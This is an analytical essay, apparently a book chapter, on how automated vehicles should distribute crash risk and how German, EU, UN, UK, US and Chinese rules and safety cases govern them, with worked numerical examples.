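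Field trials could compare how often drivers cut in front of the same car with its lamps on and off. Until such a trial produces reliable results, the risk of abuse is a better reason to monitor the lamps than to ban them, because a ban would protect automated vehicles by keeping everyone else uncertain about who is driving. But if the lamps are optional, as NHTSA proposes, an operator that worries about abuse can leave them off, so a pedestrian who sees no turquoise light still won't know whether anyone is driving.

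## Sharing risk when harm cannot be avoided

Signals and safe distances prevent most collisions between automated vehicles and other road users. They sometimes fail when a pedestrian steps out too late or a tyre bursts, and every path open to the vehicle endangers somebody. A human driver reacts before thinking, but somebody has to choose an automated vehicle's response in advance. Germany was the first country to legislate on that choice.

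### The German Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and representatives of carmakers, motorists and consumers to draw up ethical guidelines. This panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules. Rule 2 allows the state to license automated vehicles only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Under rule 5, designers should prevent dilemmas, for example by restricting where a vehicle operates, fitting better brakes and making it drive defensively. If harm becomes unavoidable, rule 7 requires the vehicle to accept damage to property or animals when that spares a person from injury.

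Even following rule 7 can lead to more harm. A vehicle that hits a road tanker to spare one pedestrian damages only property at first, but the spill may hurt many people. The Ethics Commission recognized this problem but kept the rule because software can already follow it and can't yet work out such consequences. Gerdes and Thornton accepted a similarly crude rule when they gave avoiding people priority over avoiding objects.

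Rule 8 deals with choices between one life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that he was not to blame. The Ethics Commission declined to base a rule for software on that excuse. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can either steer over the cliff or risk killing them. A human driver can decide for himself whether to risk his own life, but when the software is driving, a programmer has already made that decision for him. This concern is weaker for a driverless taxi, whose passenger couldn't have steered anyway.

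The clauses of Rule 9 are in some tension with one another. The rule bans any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and it bans offsetting victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule, but people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

The Ethics Commission tried to reconcile them by looking at when the decision is made. In a 2006 case about shooting down hijacked aircraft, Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. A programmer decides in advance, without knowing who the victims will be. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it serves even the interests of those who later die because of it, much as compulsory vaccination serves the few people it harms. But the commission would not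 conclude from this that a vehicle may kill one person to save several. Where several people are already in danger, it thought it reasonable to choose the course in which the fewest would die, but its members could not all agree and called for more research.

The argument depends heavily on the word "equally". Suppose a vehicle is heading for three people and could swerve and kill one other person instead. If chance alone decides where the four of them stand, each has a 75% chance of dying if the vehicle continues and a 25% chance if it swerves, so all four would choose the swerve beforehand. But a woman who always cycles alone is never one of the three, so the swerve raises her risk of death in such an encounter from zero to certainty. Her overall risk might still fall if automated vehicles crash much less often than human drivers. Reducing everyone's risk by some amount is a weaker condition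 than reducing it equally, but a real program could meet it.

### The German act and the EU regulation

The German parliament adopted part of this in 2021, in section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, but left out the ban on offsetting victims. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, such as life or property, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid harming one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

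A Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would protect their occupants first. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree on approving and operating these vehicles, ruled this out. If a vehicle can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside, it must not give those people's protection lower priority. This is the 2022 wording, and an Act of 12 May 2026 has since amended the decree. At a parliamentary hearing in February on a separate bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, the federal vehicle authority, KBA (2026), supported harmonising the definitions used for autonomous driving.

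The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets similar rules for the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires the automated driving system to give the highest priority to human life. When a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not apply "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics", and it may not prioritize people inside the vehicle over those outside. The avoidance strategy "should" also take account of how vulnerable the road users are, which is a weaker requirement than the "shall" in the other clauses.

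An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), leaves that passage unchanged. It adds rules for vehicles that park themselves, which may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cross or stand in their path. A vehicle at 30 km/h needs about 10 m to stop, so the manufacturer must set a lower speed wherever somebody might appear closer than that. This puts rule 5 of the German panel into practice, because the regulators have made dilemmas unlikely by limiting speed and so have little need for a rule to resolve them.

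### What the texts leave open

| Question | German Ethics Commission | German act and decree | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life or property? | Life first | Life first | Life first |
| May age or gender count? | No | No | No |
| One life or several? | No offsetting, but no agreement if all are already in danger | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Passengers or people outside? | Passengers need not sacrifice themselves, but may not sacrifice the uninvolved | People outside must not rank lower | People outside must not rank lower |
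| A small risk of death or a likely injury? | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

The EU duty to "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users could support steering towards one person instead of three. A lawyer could equally argue that it covers only manoeuvres that endanger nobody who was not already at risk. Until a court or legislator settles which reading is correct, manufacturers decide. Some lawyers find that unacceptable because European states have a duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights and should not leave such decisions to companies.

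The rules on passengers forbid a manufacturer to put pedestrians below passengers, but apparently allow it to treat them equally or put pedestrians first. Equal treatment favours pedestrians in most crashes, because a passenger is protected by a seat belt, an airbag and the car's steel body, and a crash that bruises her could kill someone on foot.

The most important practical gap concerns small risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that braking in lane gives a pedestrian a 90% chance of a broken leg and no chance of death, while swerving would leave her unhurt but carry a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone else. If "highest priority" means strict priority, the vehicle must brake and very likely break her leg. Many people would prefer the swerve. But if the vehicle may accept a tiny risk of death to avoid a probable injury, engineers need to know how large a risk it may accept, and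 neither the German act nor the EU regulation specifies this.

### The Moral Machine and the use of surveys

The best-known attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Visitors saw pictures of an automated vehicle about to crash and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, when each option killed different characters. Each session had 13 scenarios, and the choices tested nine factors, including age, gender, fitness, social status, the number of victims and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare pedestrians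 over passengers, and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally. These preferences varied in strength between regions. Respondents in East Asian and Islamic countries, for example, favoured the young less than others did.

The German rules reject the preferences about age, gender, fitness and status. In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the German panel, said that a vehicle that could hit either a child or an older person should not decide by personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable. On this view, an old man has the same claim to protection as a child, however many people would rather save the child. The preference for people who cross legally is harder to classify, because crossing on red is an action rather than a personal characteristic.

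There are also reasons to doubt what the survey measured. Its respondents chose to take part, and the pictures showed details that a vehicle's sensors can't reliably detect, such as someone's profession. Respondents also had to choose a victim in every scenario. *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) reported that when people could also choose to treat both sides equally, most did so for characteristics such as age and gender. Answers also depend on where people imagine themselves. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported that people approved of vehicles that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but were less willing to buy one.

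Surveys should still have some influence on policy. Before imposing a policy, legislators need to know whether most people find it repugnant, and asking the public is better than asking only the engineers. But a majority's preference can't override a minority's right to equal protection. Surveys are most useful where the law permits several answers, such as how much delay people would accept to give cyclists more room. Respondents can answer that question from their own experience, without having to imagine choosing between a doctor and a homeless man.

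### How much room to leave a cyclist

A vehicle overtaking a cyclist with a lorry alongside has to choose its position between them. Moving towards the lorry lowers the cyclist's risk and raises the passenger's. Probably nobody will be hurt on any one journey, whichever position the vehicle takes. But a fleet makes this choice many times a day, and over enough journeys, where its vehicles drive in the lane affects who gets injured.

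The 2020 expert report to the European Commission recommended handling dilemmas with principles for distributing risk. This approach treats an emergency as an extreme case of ordinary driving and uses the same method for both. For each path the vehicle could take, the software calculates the risk to each person nearby by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm.

In an invented example, an automated vehicle carrying a passenger can pass closer to a cyclist or closer to a lorry. Harm is measured on a scale where 1 is death. A collision with the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.8. A collision with the lorry would cause a harm of 0.5 to the passenger and 0.1 to the lorry driver. The figures below are for a billion such passes.

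| | Closer to the cyclist | Closer to the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist | 5 | 3 |
| Collisions with the lorry | 1 | 5 |
| Cyclist's risk | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Passenger's risk | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Lorry driver's risk | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Total risk | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Worst-off person's risk | 4.0 | 2.5 |

A planner that minimises total risk passes closer to the cyclist, while one that minimises the risk to the worst-off person passes closer to the lorry. The cyclist has a good case for the second policy, because only the passenger benefits from overtaking. The passenger could reply that this policy does more harm overall. But here the extra total harm is modest and the cyclist's risk falls substantially, which favours passing closer to the lorry.

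The estimates may be wrong too. If collisions with the cyclist are more than one and a half times as likely as the software estimates on both paths, passing closer to the lorry also gives the smaller total. No single vehicle could measure risks this small, so engineers would have to infer them from the records of a whole fleet, probably more from near misses than from crashes.

A third option is to stay behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone, which lowers everyone's risk and delays the vehicle by only a few seconds. Any method that compares only ways of overtaking will miss this option, so the planner should have to evaluate slowing down before it distributes risk between people.

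### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) built such a planner and described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. It generates many possible paths. For each path, it estimates the risk to each nearby person as probability times harm, and it then compares the paths with a cost function. The harm estimate depends on factors such as impact speed and whether the person is inside a vehicle. This is one way to follow the EU's instruction to consider vulnerability.

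Geisslinger and colleagues combined five principles:

- minimise the overall risk
- give priority to the worst-off person
- treat people equally
- take account of who is responsible for the risk
- keep risk below a maximum acceptable level

The cost function turns several of these into weighted terms. A simplified version, with only two of them, is:

J = T + w × W

T is the total risk on a path, W is the risk to the worst-off person, and w is the weight an engineer gives to W. In the example above, a weight of 0.5 gives a combined risk of 6.60 for passing closer to the cyclist and 6.65 for passing closer to the lorry, so the vehicle passes closer to the cyclist. A weight of 0.6 gives 7.0 and 6.9, so it passes closer to the lorry. Raising the weight by 0.1 therefore moves the whole fleet away from cyclists and towards lorries. Few people outside the company would notice, and the German act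 and the EU regulation would apparently permit either setting.

The cap on acceptable risk works differently, because it applies however much other people would benefit from an exception. With a cap of 3 in the example, the vehicle may not pass closer to the cyclist, whatever the weights. With a cap of 2, it may not overtake on either path and has to wait. The dose limit in Goodall's model, borrowed from radiation protection, works the same way. The cap is less useful in an emergency, when every path may exceed it and the vehicle still has to take one.

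The responsibility principle needs more caution. It seems fair for a driver who cuts in recklessly to bear more of the resulting risk than a bystander. But if the planner discounts the risk to anyone who breaks a traffic rule, it will also take less care around people like Elaine Herzberg, who crossed a road where she had no right of way. The planner could use a small discount to choose between two otherwise equal paths, but a large one would punish jaywalking with a risk of death, a penalty no legislature has authorised.

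Equal treatment also limits how accurate the harm estimate may be. An older pedestrian is likely to suffer worse injuries than a young adult at the same speed, so a precise estimate would use age, and the vehicle would then steer towards the younger person. The bans on weighing personal characteristics rule this out when the vehicle can't avoid harming one of them. They still allow a vehicle to slow down early for children or for somebody with a walking frame, since this doesn't mean sacrificing another person's life. However, the planner can count only the people it detects, and detection may work less well for some pedestrians than for others.

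Geisslinger and colleagues showed the planner's behaviour in selected situations, then analysed the effects of the principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The results show that a planner can apply several ethical principles across varied traffic without a separate rule for each dilemma. They don't show that it would reduce injuries on a real street, because that depends on whether its estimates of probability and harm are right. Simulation can show legislators who gains and who loses when the weights change, but it can't determine which weights are correct.

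### Are trolley cases relevant?

Much of the public debate about automated vehicles began with trolley cases. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer onto a track with five workers or a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who later named the trolley problem, asked why a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one, but may not push a large man off a bridge to stop it, when both actions kill one person and save five. She and Foot took it for granted which actions were acceptable and wanted to explain why, not to decide how a vehicle should behave.

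*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) identifies three differences between trolley cases and the programming of automated vehicles. First, many people decide in advance how a vehicle should respond and can take any number of considerations into account, whereas the person at the switch decides alone and immediately. Second, manufacturers can't set aside questions of moral and legal responsibility, as trolley cases do. Third, vehicles have to respond based on probabilities rather than the certain outcomes assumed in trolley cases.

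In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that cases where a vehicle must choose its victim will be rare and that their assumptions conflict, since a vehicle with enough control to make that choice usually has enough to avoid a collision. He would pay more attention to mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view or turning across oncoming traffic. Because vehicles with the same software all act alike, a choice about how they handle these situations is a policy for a whole society. People disagree about such policies, so he thinks political philosophy, which deals with making decisions despite disagreement, has as much to offer as moral theory.

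In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2020) defends the use of trolley cases. He argues that their rarity doesn't matter because philosophers use them to isolate morally relevant factors, much as scientists simplify conditions in a laboratory. He also argues that the differences Nyholm and Smids list don't make the cases useless, because a principle for choosing under uncertainty should also give an acceptable answer when the probabilities are zero or one.

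Keeling is right about that use. If the probabilities are set to certainty, the principle of minimising total risk would require a vehicle to mount the pavement and kill one bystander to save two people who had walked in front of it. Anyone who rejects that result needs a further principle, such as the ban on sacrificing the uninvolved, and that lesson applies to smaller risks too. The case for minimising total risk looks weaker after this test than it did in the overtaking example.

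But a trolley case gives a planner no guidance on how much a one-in-a-million risk to a bystander should count, or on how fast the vehicle should have been going beforehand. Nyholm and Smids are right that responsibility and uncertainty change the decision, and Himmelreich is right about where engineers should spend most of their time. His argument about control is less secure, because a vehicle will sometimes be able to change direction when it can't stop. Tyres have limited grip, and using it for braking leaves less for steering.

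A rough calculation also supports his emphasis on ordinary driving. Suppose that each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides passed ten cyclists in the way described above, probably far more than they do, for a total of 260 million passes a year. Passing closer to the cyclist would cause harm equivalent to about 1.2 deaths a year, nearly all of it to cyclists. Passing closer to the lorry would cause harm equivalent to about 1.4 deaths, less than half of it to cyclists. Whoever set the vehicles' position in the lane would have made much the same choice between cyclists and passengers as in a dilemma, even though no vehicle would ever face one.

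## What regulators require before a vehicle may drive

A state could make leaving cyclists a minimum distance a condition of approval for automated vehicles. Vehicle regulations have traditionally set measurable requirements like this, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed, which a car either meets or fails. American law still requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley.

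This method works better for brakes than for driving. A test track can reproduce only a small share of the encounters that a vehicle will have with pedestrians, and a manufacturer that knows which ones are in the test can tune its software to them. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles kept performance requirements and tests, but it also requires manufacturers to document that their systems pose no unreasonable risk during the systems' lifetime. The EU added this requirement because the systems are complex, according to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

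### Two UN texts

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules further reduced its reliance on testing on 24 June 2026, when it adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries regulate vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

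Neither text has had much effect on the road so far. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month, but the notice is more authoritative. The global technical regulation has no direct legal effect in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

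### Duties towards other road users

The duties to people outside the vehicle are brief. Under the January 2026 draft, which Sidley quotes, the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision". The ADS must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and if it can't avoid a collision, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, adds that the draft requires the ADS to follow traffic rules, react appropriately to priority vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. The later amendments that GlobalAutoRegs lists mostly concern numbering, fallback requirements and data recording.

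The duty to limit severity covers braking that can lessen an impact but not prevent it, which the fifth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety leaves out, though the words "aim to" allow some leeway. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, uses "aim to" for requirements that a system should generally meet but that may not always be appropriate or achievable.

"Cause" is harder to interpret, because a manufacturer could argue that a pedestrian who crosses where she has no right of way caused the collision herself. A proposal on the guidance to the two texts, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would remove "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the requirements, on the grounds that the vehicle does not cause some collisions and cannot avoid others, for instance when somebody suddenly appears in the way. That is true, but how suddenly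 a person appears depends partly on the vehicle's speed. A vehicle passing parked cars can stop for somebody who steps out 10 m ahead if it is travelling at 30 km/h, but not at 50 km/h. If regulators judge only what the vehicle did after the person appeared, they will find no fault with the faster vehicle.

The main dispute about traffic rules is how to check compliance. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to draft EU rules that would let an authority verify by audit alone that a vehicle follows other countries' traffic rules. It wanted tests in real traffic in each country, and physical tests of whether the vehicle detects that it has crossed a border. The objection has merit, since even a carefully formalised overtaking rule can wrongly assess ordinary driving. China has developed a more detailed method. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology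 on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes 12 core driving tasks and 398 criteria, which testers check in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads.

The vehicle must also respond to officials, whom the UN texts call road-safety agents. Draft guidance from the UK, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists instructions such as to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a particular road. Officials may give them through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. Under another proposal that GlobalAutoRegs records, the ADS could respond by handing control to the person in the driver's seat, which isn't possible in an empty taxi. Listing possible instructions also doesn't make them easier to recognise. The Waymo vehicle that tried to get past highway patrol cars in California had to recognise on its own that the officers were holding back traffic.

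### Giving content to "unreasonable disruption"

The regulation forbids only unreasonable disruption to other traffic. A ban on all disruption would make driving impossible, since even a vehicle slowing down makes those behind it slow down too. The UN's experts have been writing guidance on what counts as unreasonable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records an April revision in which Britain replaced a passage about preventing normal interaction with one about allowing it, and acknowledged that normal driving "may technically require" others to adapt. The revision's examples are joining a road from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic.

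These examples protect a manufacturer from an absurd reading of the rule, but they are easy cases. The guidance would be more useful if it dealt with harder ones, such as a vehicle that waits behind a parked van because it may not cross the line, a vehicle stuck in a crowd because nobody will let it through, or the Google car that drove at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone in 2015. If ten drivers followed that car for a mile, each lost about 47 seconds, or nearly eight minutes in total. Someone still has to decide whether the lower speed justified the delay.

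The guidance can't give binding answers in such cases. According to another proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance adds no requirements, its examples are neither exhaustive nor compulsory, and authorities should assess each safety case on its merits. By July, the experts had worked through nearly 60 requests to change the guidance. The forum is due to consider the document in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

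### Are animals road users?

In May 2026 an expert from the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft regulation already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, so vehicles would have to allow for it anyway. Some experts replied that the definition was critical and asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the matter until July, so the definition went to the June vote without the change.

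The July proposal was meant to achieve the same thing through the guidance. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "other road user" would cover two groups: people who use the road deliberately and know its rules, and other sentient beings who can't be expected to respond predictably, such as children and animals. The manufacturer's safety case would have to address both. The proposal isn't among the kinds of change that GlobalAutoRegs lists as accepted at the July meeting, but the list is not exhaustive, so it is unclear whether the proposal was accepted.

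The objection about insects is weak, because a definition could be limited to animals above a certain size or to those that scientists have good reason to think can suffer. A stronger objection is that the proposal uses one term both to predict movement and to decide whose injury matters more. Grouping a child with a dog makes sense for prediction, since either may run out after a ball, but the German and EU rules on unavoidable harm put human life first. A duty to "other road users" that made no distinction could conflict with those rules. The drafters could avoid this by requiring vehicles to detect and anticipate animals as well, while keeping a separate priority for people.

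Leaving animals out is also a moral choice. A manufacturer may still program its vehicles to brake for a deer, because hitting one can wreck a car, but it has much less reason to do so for a hedgehog.

### How a safety case works

The UN texts set no numerical performance requirements, so the manufacturer has to argue that its vehicle is safe enough. It does this in a safety case, which sets out claims about the vehicle, the evidence for them, and arguments connecting the two.

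A company might claim that its vehicles yield safely to pedestrians at unmarked corners in their operating area. It would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the sensors detect a person at the kerb at night, that the prediction software allows for that person stepping into the road, and that the vehicle approaches slowly enough to stop. It would support each claim with track tests, road tests or simulation, then argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

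The last step is difficult even with good evidence. Suppose the vehicle yields correctly in all 10,000 simulated encounters (an invented figure). If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The company can then be 95% confident that the vehicle fails in fewer than three encounters in 10,000. But a fleet with 100,000 such encounters a day could still fail 30 times a day. More runs would tighten the estimate only if the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, so the texts require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible, and authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

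An authority also examines the company. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures that covers the vehicle from development to use on the road, with periodic internal and external audits. For instance, the authority checks that the company's safety policy recognises the risks of its work, assigns responsibility and includes evidence of commitment to safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These requirements could have helped in Tempe, where investigators listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the factors in Elaine Herzberg's death. But an auditor who finds the procedures in order has learned little about how close the vehicles pass to cyclists, because a well-run company can still set a bad threshold for passing distance.

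After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority quickly of critical events, follow up with short-term reports and report periodically on broader trends. The vehicle must also store data that investigators can retrieve. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs would include systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements among reportable failures. A single close pass may be bad luck, but repeated ones at the same corner indicate how the software drives. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report the distance driven, because crash counts mean little without it. For example, Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose as its fleet grew.

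In September 2026 the UK listed inconsistencies between the requirements of Regulation No. 185 and its section on assessment, GlobalAutoRegs reports. They include requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions that match no requirement. This is partly untidy drafting, which a second group of experts can correct by its January 2029 deadline. Until then, two authorities could reasonably ask for different proof of compliance with the same requirement.

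### The competent and careful driver

The general standard for all this evidence is that an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Courts have long made a similar comparison between drivers and an imagined reasonable person. But a court judges one driver on one occasion, while an authority has to judge software before it has driven most of the journeys it will make.

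The imagined competent and careful driver is safer than the average driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have two crashes per million kilometres, and that drunk, distracted or reckless driving makes up 10% of the distance but causes 40% of the crashes. The rate for the other 90% of driving is then 2 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 1.3. An ADS with 1.6 crashes per million kilometres would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a competent and careful one. Allowing it on the road might still save lives if it replaced the worst drivers, but it would increase crashes if it replaced careful ones.

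The law reform bodies of Great Britain considered this choice before Parliament legislated. Their joint report on automated vehicles, available on the Scottish Law Commission's website, discusses three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause a fault accident, and safer than the average driver. Some of those consulted thought all three were too low. The report also considers how fairly the risk would be distributed among different people and whether anyone could measure compliance.

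Crash rates can hide that unfairness. In the invented figures below, the ADS has less than half as many collisions as careful human drivers over the same distance, but hits more pedestrians.

| Collisions per 100 million km | Careful human drivers | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles | 100 | 40 |
| With pedestrians | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 105 | 48 |

This ADS is much better than the humans overall, but it fails on pedestrian safety, and pedestrians gain little from the collisions it avoids with other cars. Regulators could instead judge each kind of manoeuvre separately. That would protect pedestrians better, but it could keep a vehicle off the road because of a weakness in one rare manoeuvre, even if the vehicle would prevent many deaths overall.

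The draft UN guidance lets manufacturers choose how to compare an ADS with a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the UK proposed in May to recognise both reference-driver and behaviour-based approaches. Reference-driver approaches compare the ADS with a driver that may be a mathematical model or based on data from real drivers, while behaviour-based approaches presumably compare it with what a careful driver does. The July text, in GlobalAutoRegs, describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". It does not presume that any one approach is better, but manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, taking account of national differences.

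That freedom can decide the result. If the pedestrian steps out 20 m in front of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, an ADS that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² hits her at about 22 km/h. A reference driver who is also travelling at 50 km/h but needs a full second to respond hits her at about 39 km/h, so the ADS looks far better. But a careful driver might have slowed to 40 km/h because of the parked cars. He would then hit her at about 15 km/h, even with the slower response, and the ADS would look worse. Both comparisons assume the same human reflexes and brakes, and differ only in whether careful driving includes the speed of approach.

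A safety assessment should cover how a vehicle drives before danger appears, because much of what people mean by careful driving happens before anything has gone wrong. The ETSC made a similar complaint about the draft EU rules, which required a vehicle to anticipate danger but didn't explicitly make this part of the assessment. Authorities could ask for a comparison of overall crash rates and a comparison for each manoeuvre that puts people outside the vehicle at risk, starting well before the danger appears.

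### Britain's statement of safety principles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of the safety principles they will use to assess vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain become safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim covers a vehicle that rarely crashes itself but holds up traffic so much that other drivers overtake it dangerously.

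Under the Act, each authorisation also names an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the vehicle behaves while its automated driving system is on. During that time, the person in the driver's seat is generally protected from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, and the entity faces civil sanctions or the loss of its authorisation. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal roles, states that the full authorisation regime has not yet started. The statement of principles therefore can't yet keep an unsafe vehicle off British roads, and its wording is still worth debating.

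A statement of principles is easier to revise than an Act, and ministers have to defend it in public. It could therefore settle some of what the UN guidance leaves open, such as whether a vehicle must be as safe as a careful driver for pedestrians considered separately. If it only repeats the Act's wording, manufacturers will have to choose between the methods themselves, as they do under the UN texts.

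### The United States and China

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, helped negotiate the global technical regulation and asked for public comment on it in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of a regulation once the forum has established it. If the country decides it can't, it must explain why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write this regulation into its own rules, because a general standard of reasonable safety fits badly with a US law that requires specific and objective standards.

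NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for public comments on the topics the guidance should cover. It will accept comments until 31 July 2027 and may extend the period. The agency plans to publish draft chapters one at a time and then combine them, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Possible subjects include safety cases, work zones, emergency responders and compliance with different states' laws. These are well chosen, given Waymo's trouble on California's freeways. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand the agency's authority and replace many of the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

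Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could work badly under American law. In Europe, an authority reviews the safety case before approving the vehicle. If the United States adopted safety cases but kept self-certification, nobody outside the company might read them until something went wrong. Consumer Reports therefore wants NHTSA or another independent expert to test the claims, and wants safety cases to supplement the existing standards rather than replace them. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of American adults said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. In an earlier survey, 68% wanted stricter standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones. These answers suggest that self-certification alone would not satisfy the public, though they don't establish how strict the standards should be.

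China's representative told the UN's experts in January that the national regulation would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published the mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

The two approaches differ in how they deal with a vehicle that can't continue. The Chinese standard, as GlobalAutoRegs describes it for Level 3 systems, requires the vehicle to be able to change lanes and to aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The UN's experts have left part of this question for later, agreeing in July to do more work on cases where the vehicle's stopping place may have contributed to a collision. A stopped vehicle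 is considerably more dangerous to a driver coming round a bend if it is in her lane than if it is at the roadside, so the more prescriptive Chinese rule has an advantage here.

### What a voluntary ethics standard can do

In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 39003, which gives guidance on the ethics of autonomous vehicle safety. Designers are meant to consider ethical questions when they design how a vehicle makes decisions, but the guidance doesn't specify which decisions the vehicle should reach.

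A voluntary standard such as ISO 39003 can still be useful. A company that follows it has to discuss the distance to a cyclist as an ethical matter as well as a technical one, and an engineer who objects to a setting can point to a recognised document. Voluntary standards can also gain influence through official rules. A proposal for the UN guidance lists several industry documents on safety measurements as resources, and a manufacturer could cite ISO 39003 in its safety case. An authority could then ask what the company had considered and why it made its choices.

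The guidance can't ensure that two companies make the same choice. Both could seriously consider how much space to leave cyclists, with one choosing 1.5 m and the other 1 m, and both could say that they had followed the guidance. A company that would rather not discuss the matter can ignore the guidance altogether, unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists.

### Who ends up writing the rules

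Regulators have good reason to set outcomes and leave the method open, because they can't foresee every encounter and a detailed rule may lock in the technology of its time. A requirement for a particular sensor, for example, could keep out a better one. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle administrators, supported the UN draft because it favours performance over prescription. A general duty also covers conduct that no test does, so a manufacturer can't defend a vehicle that frightens pedestrians by showing that it passed every required test.

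The objection is that the company still supplies the numbers, and now also defines what failure rate counts as reasonable and which hypothetical driver the vehicle is compared with. If the authority accepts the safety case, those standards become, in practice, the rules for everyone who shares the road with the fleet, although no legislator voted on them.

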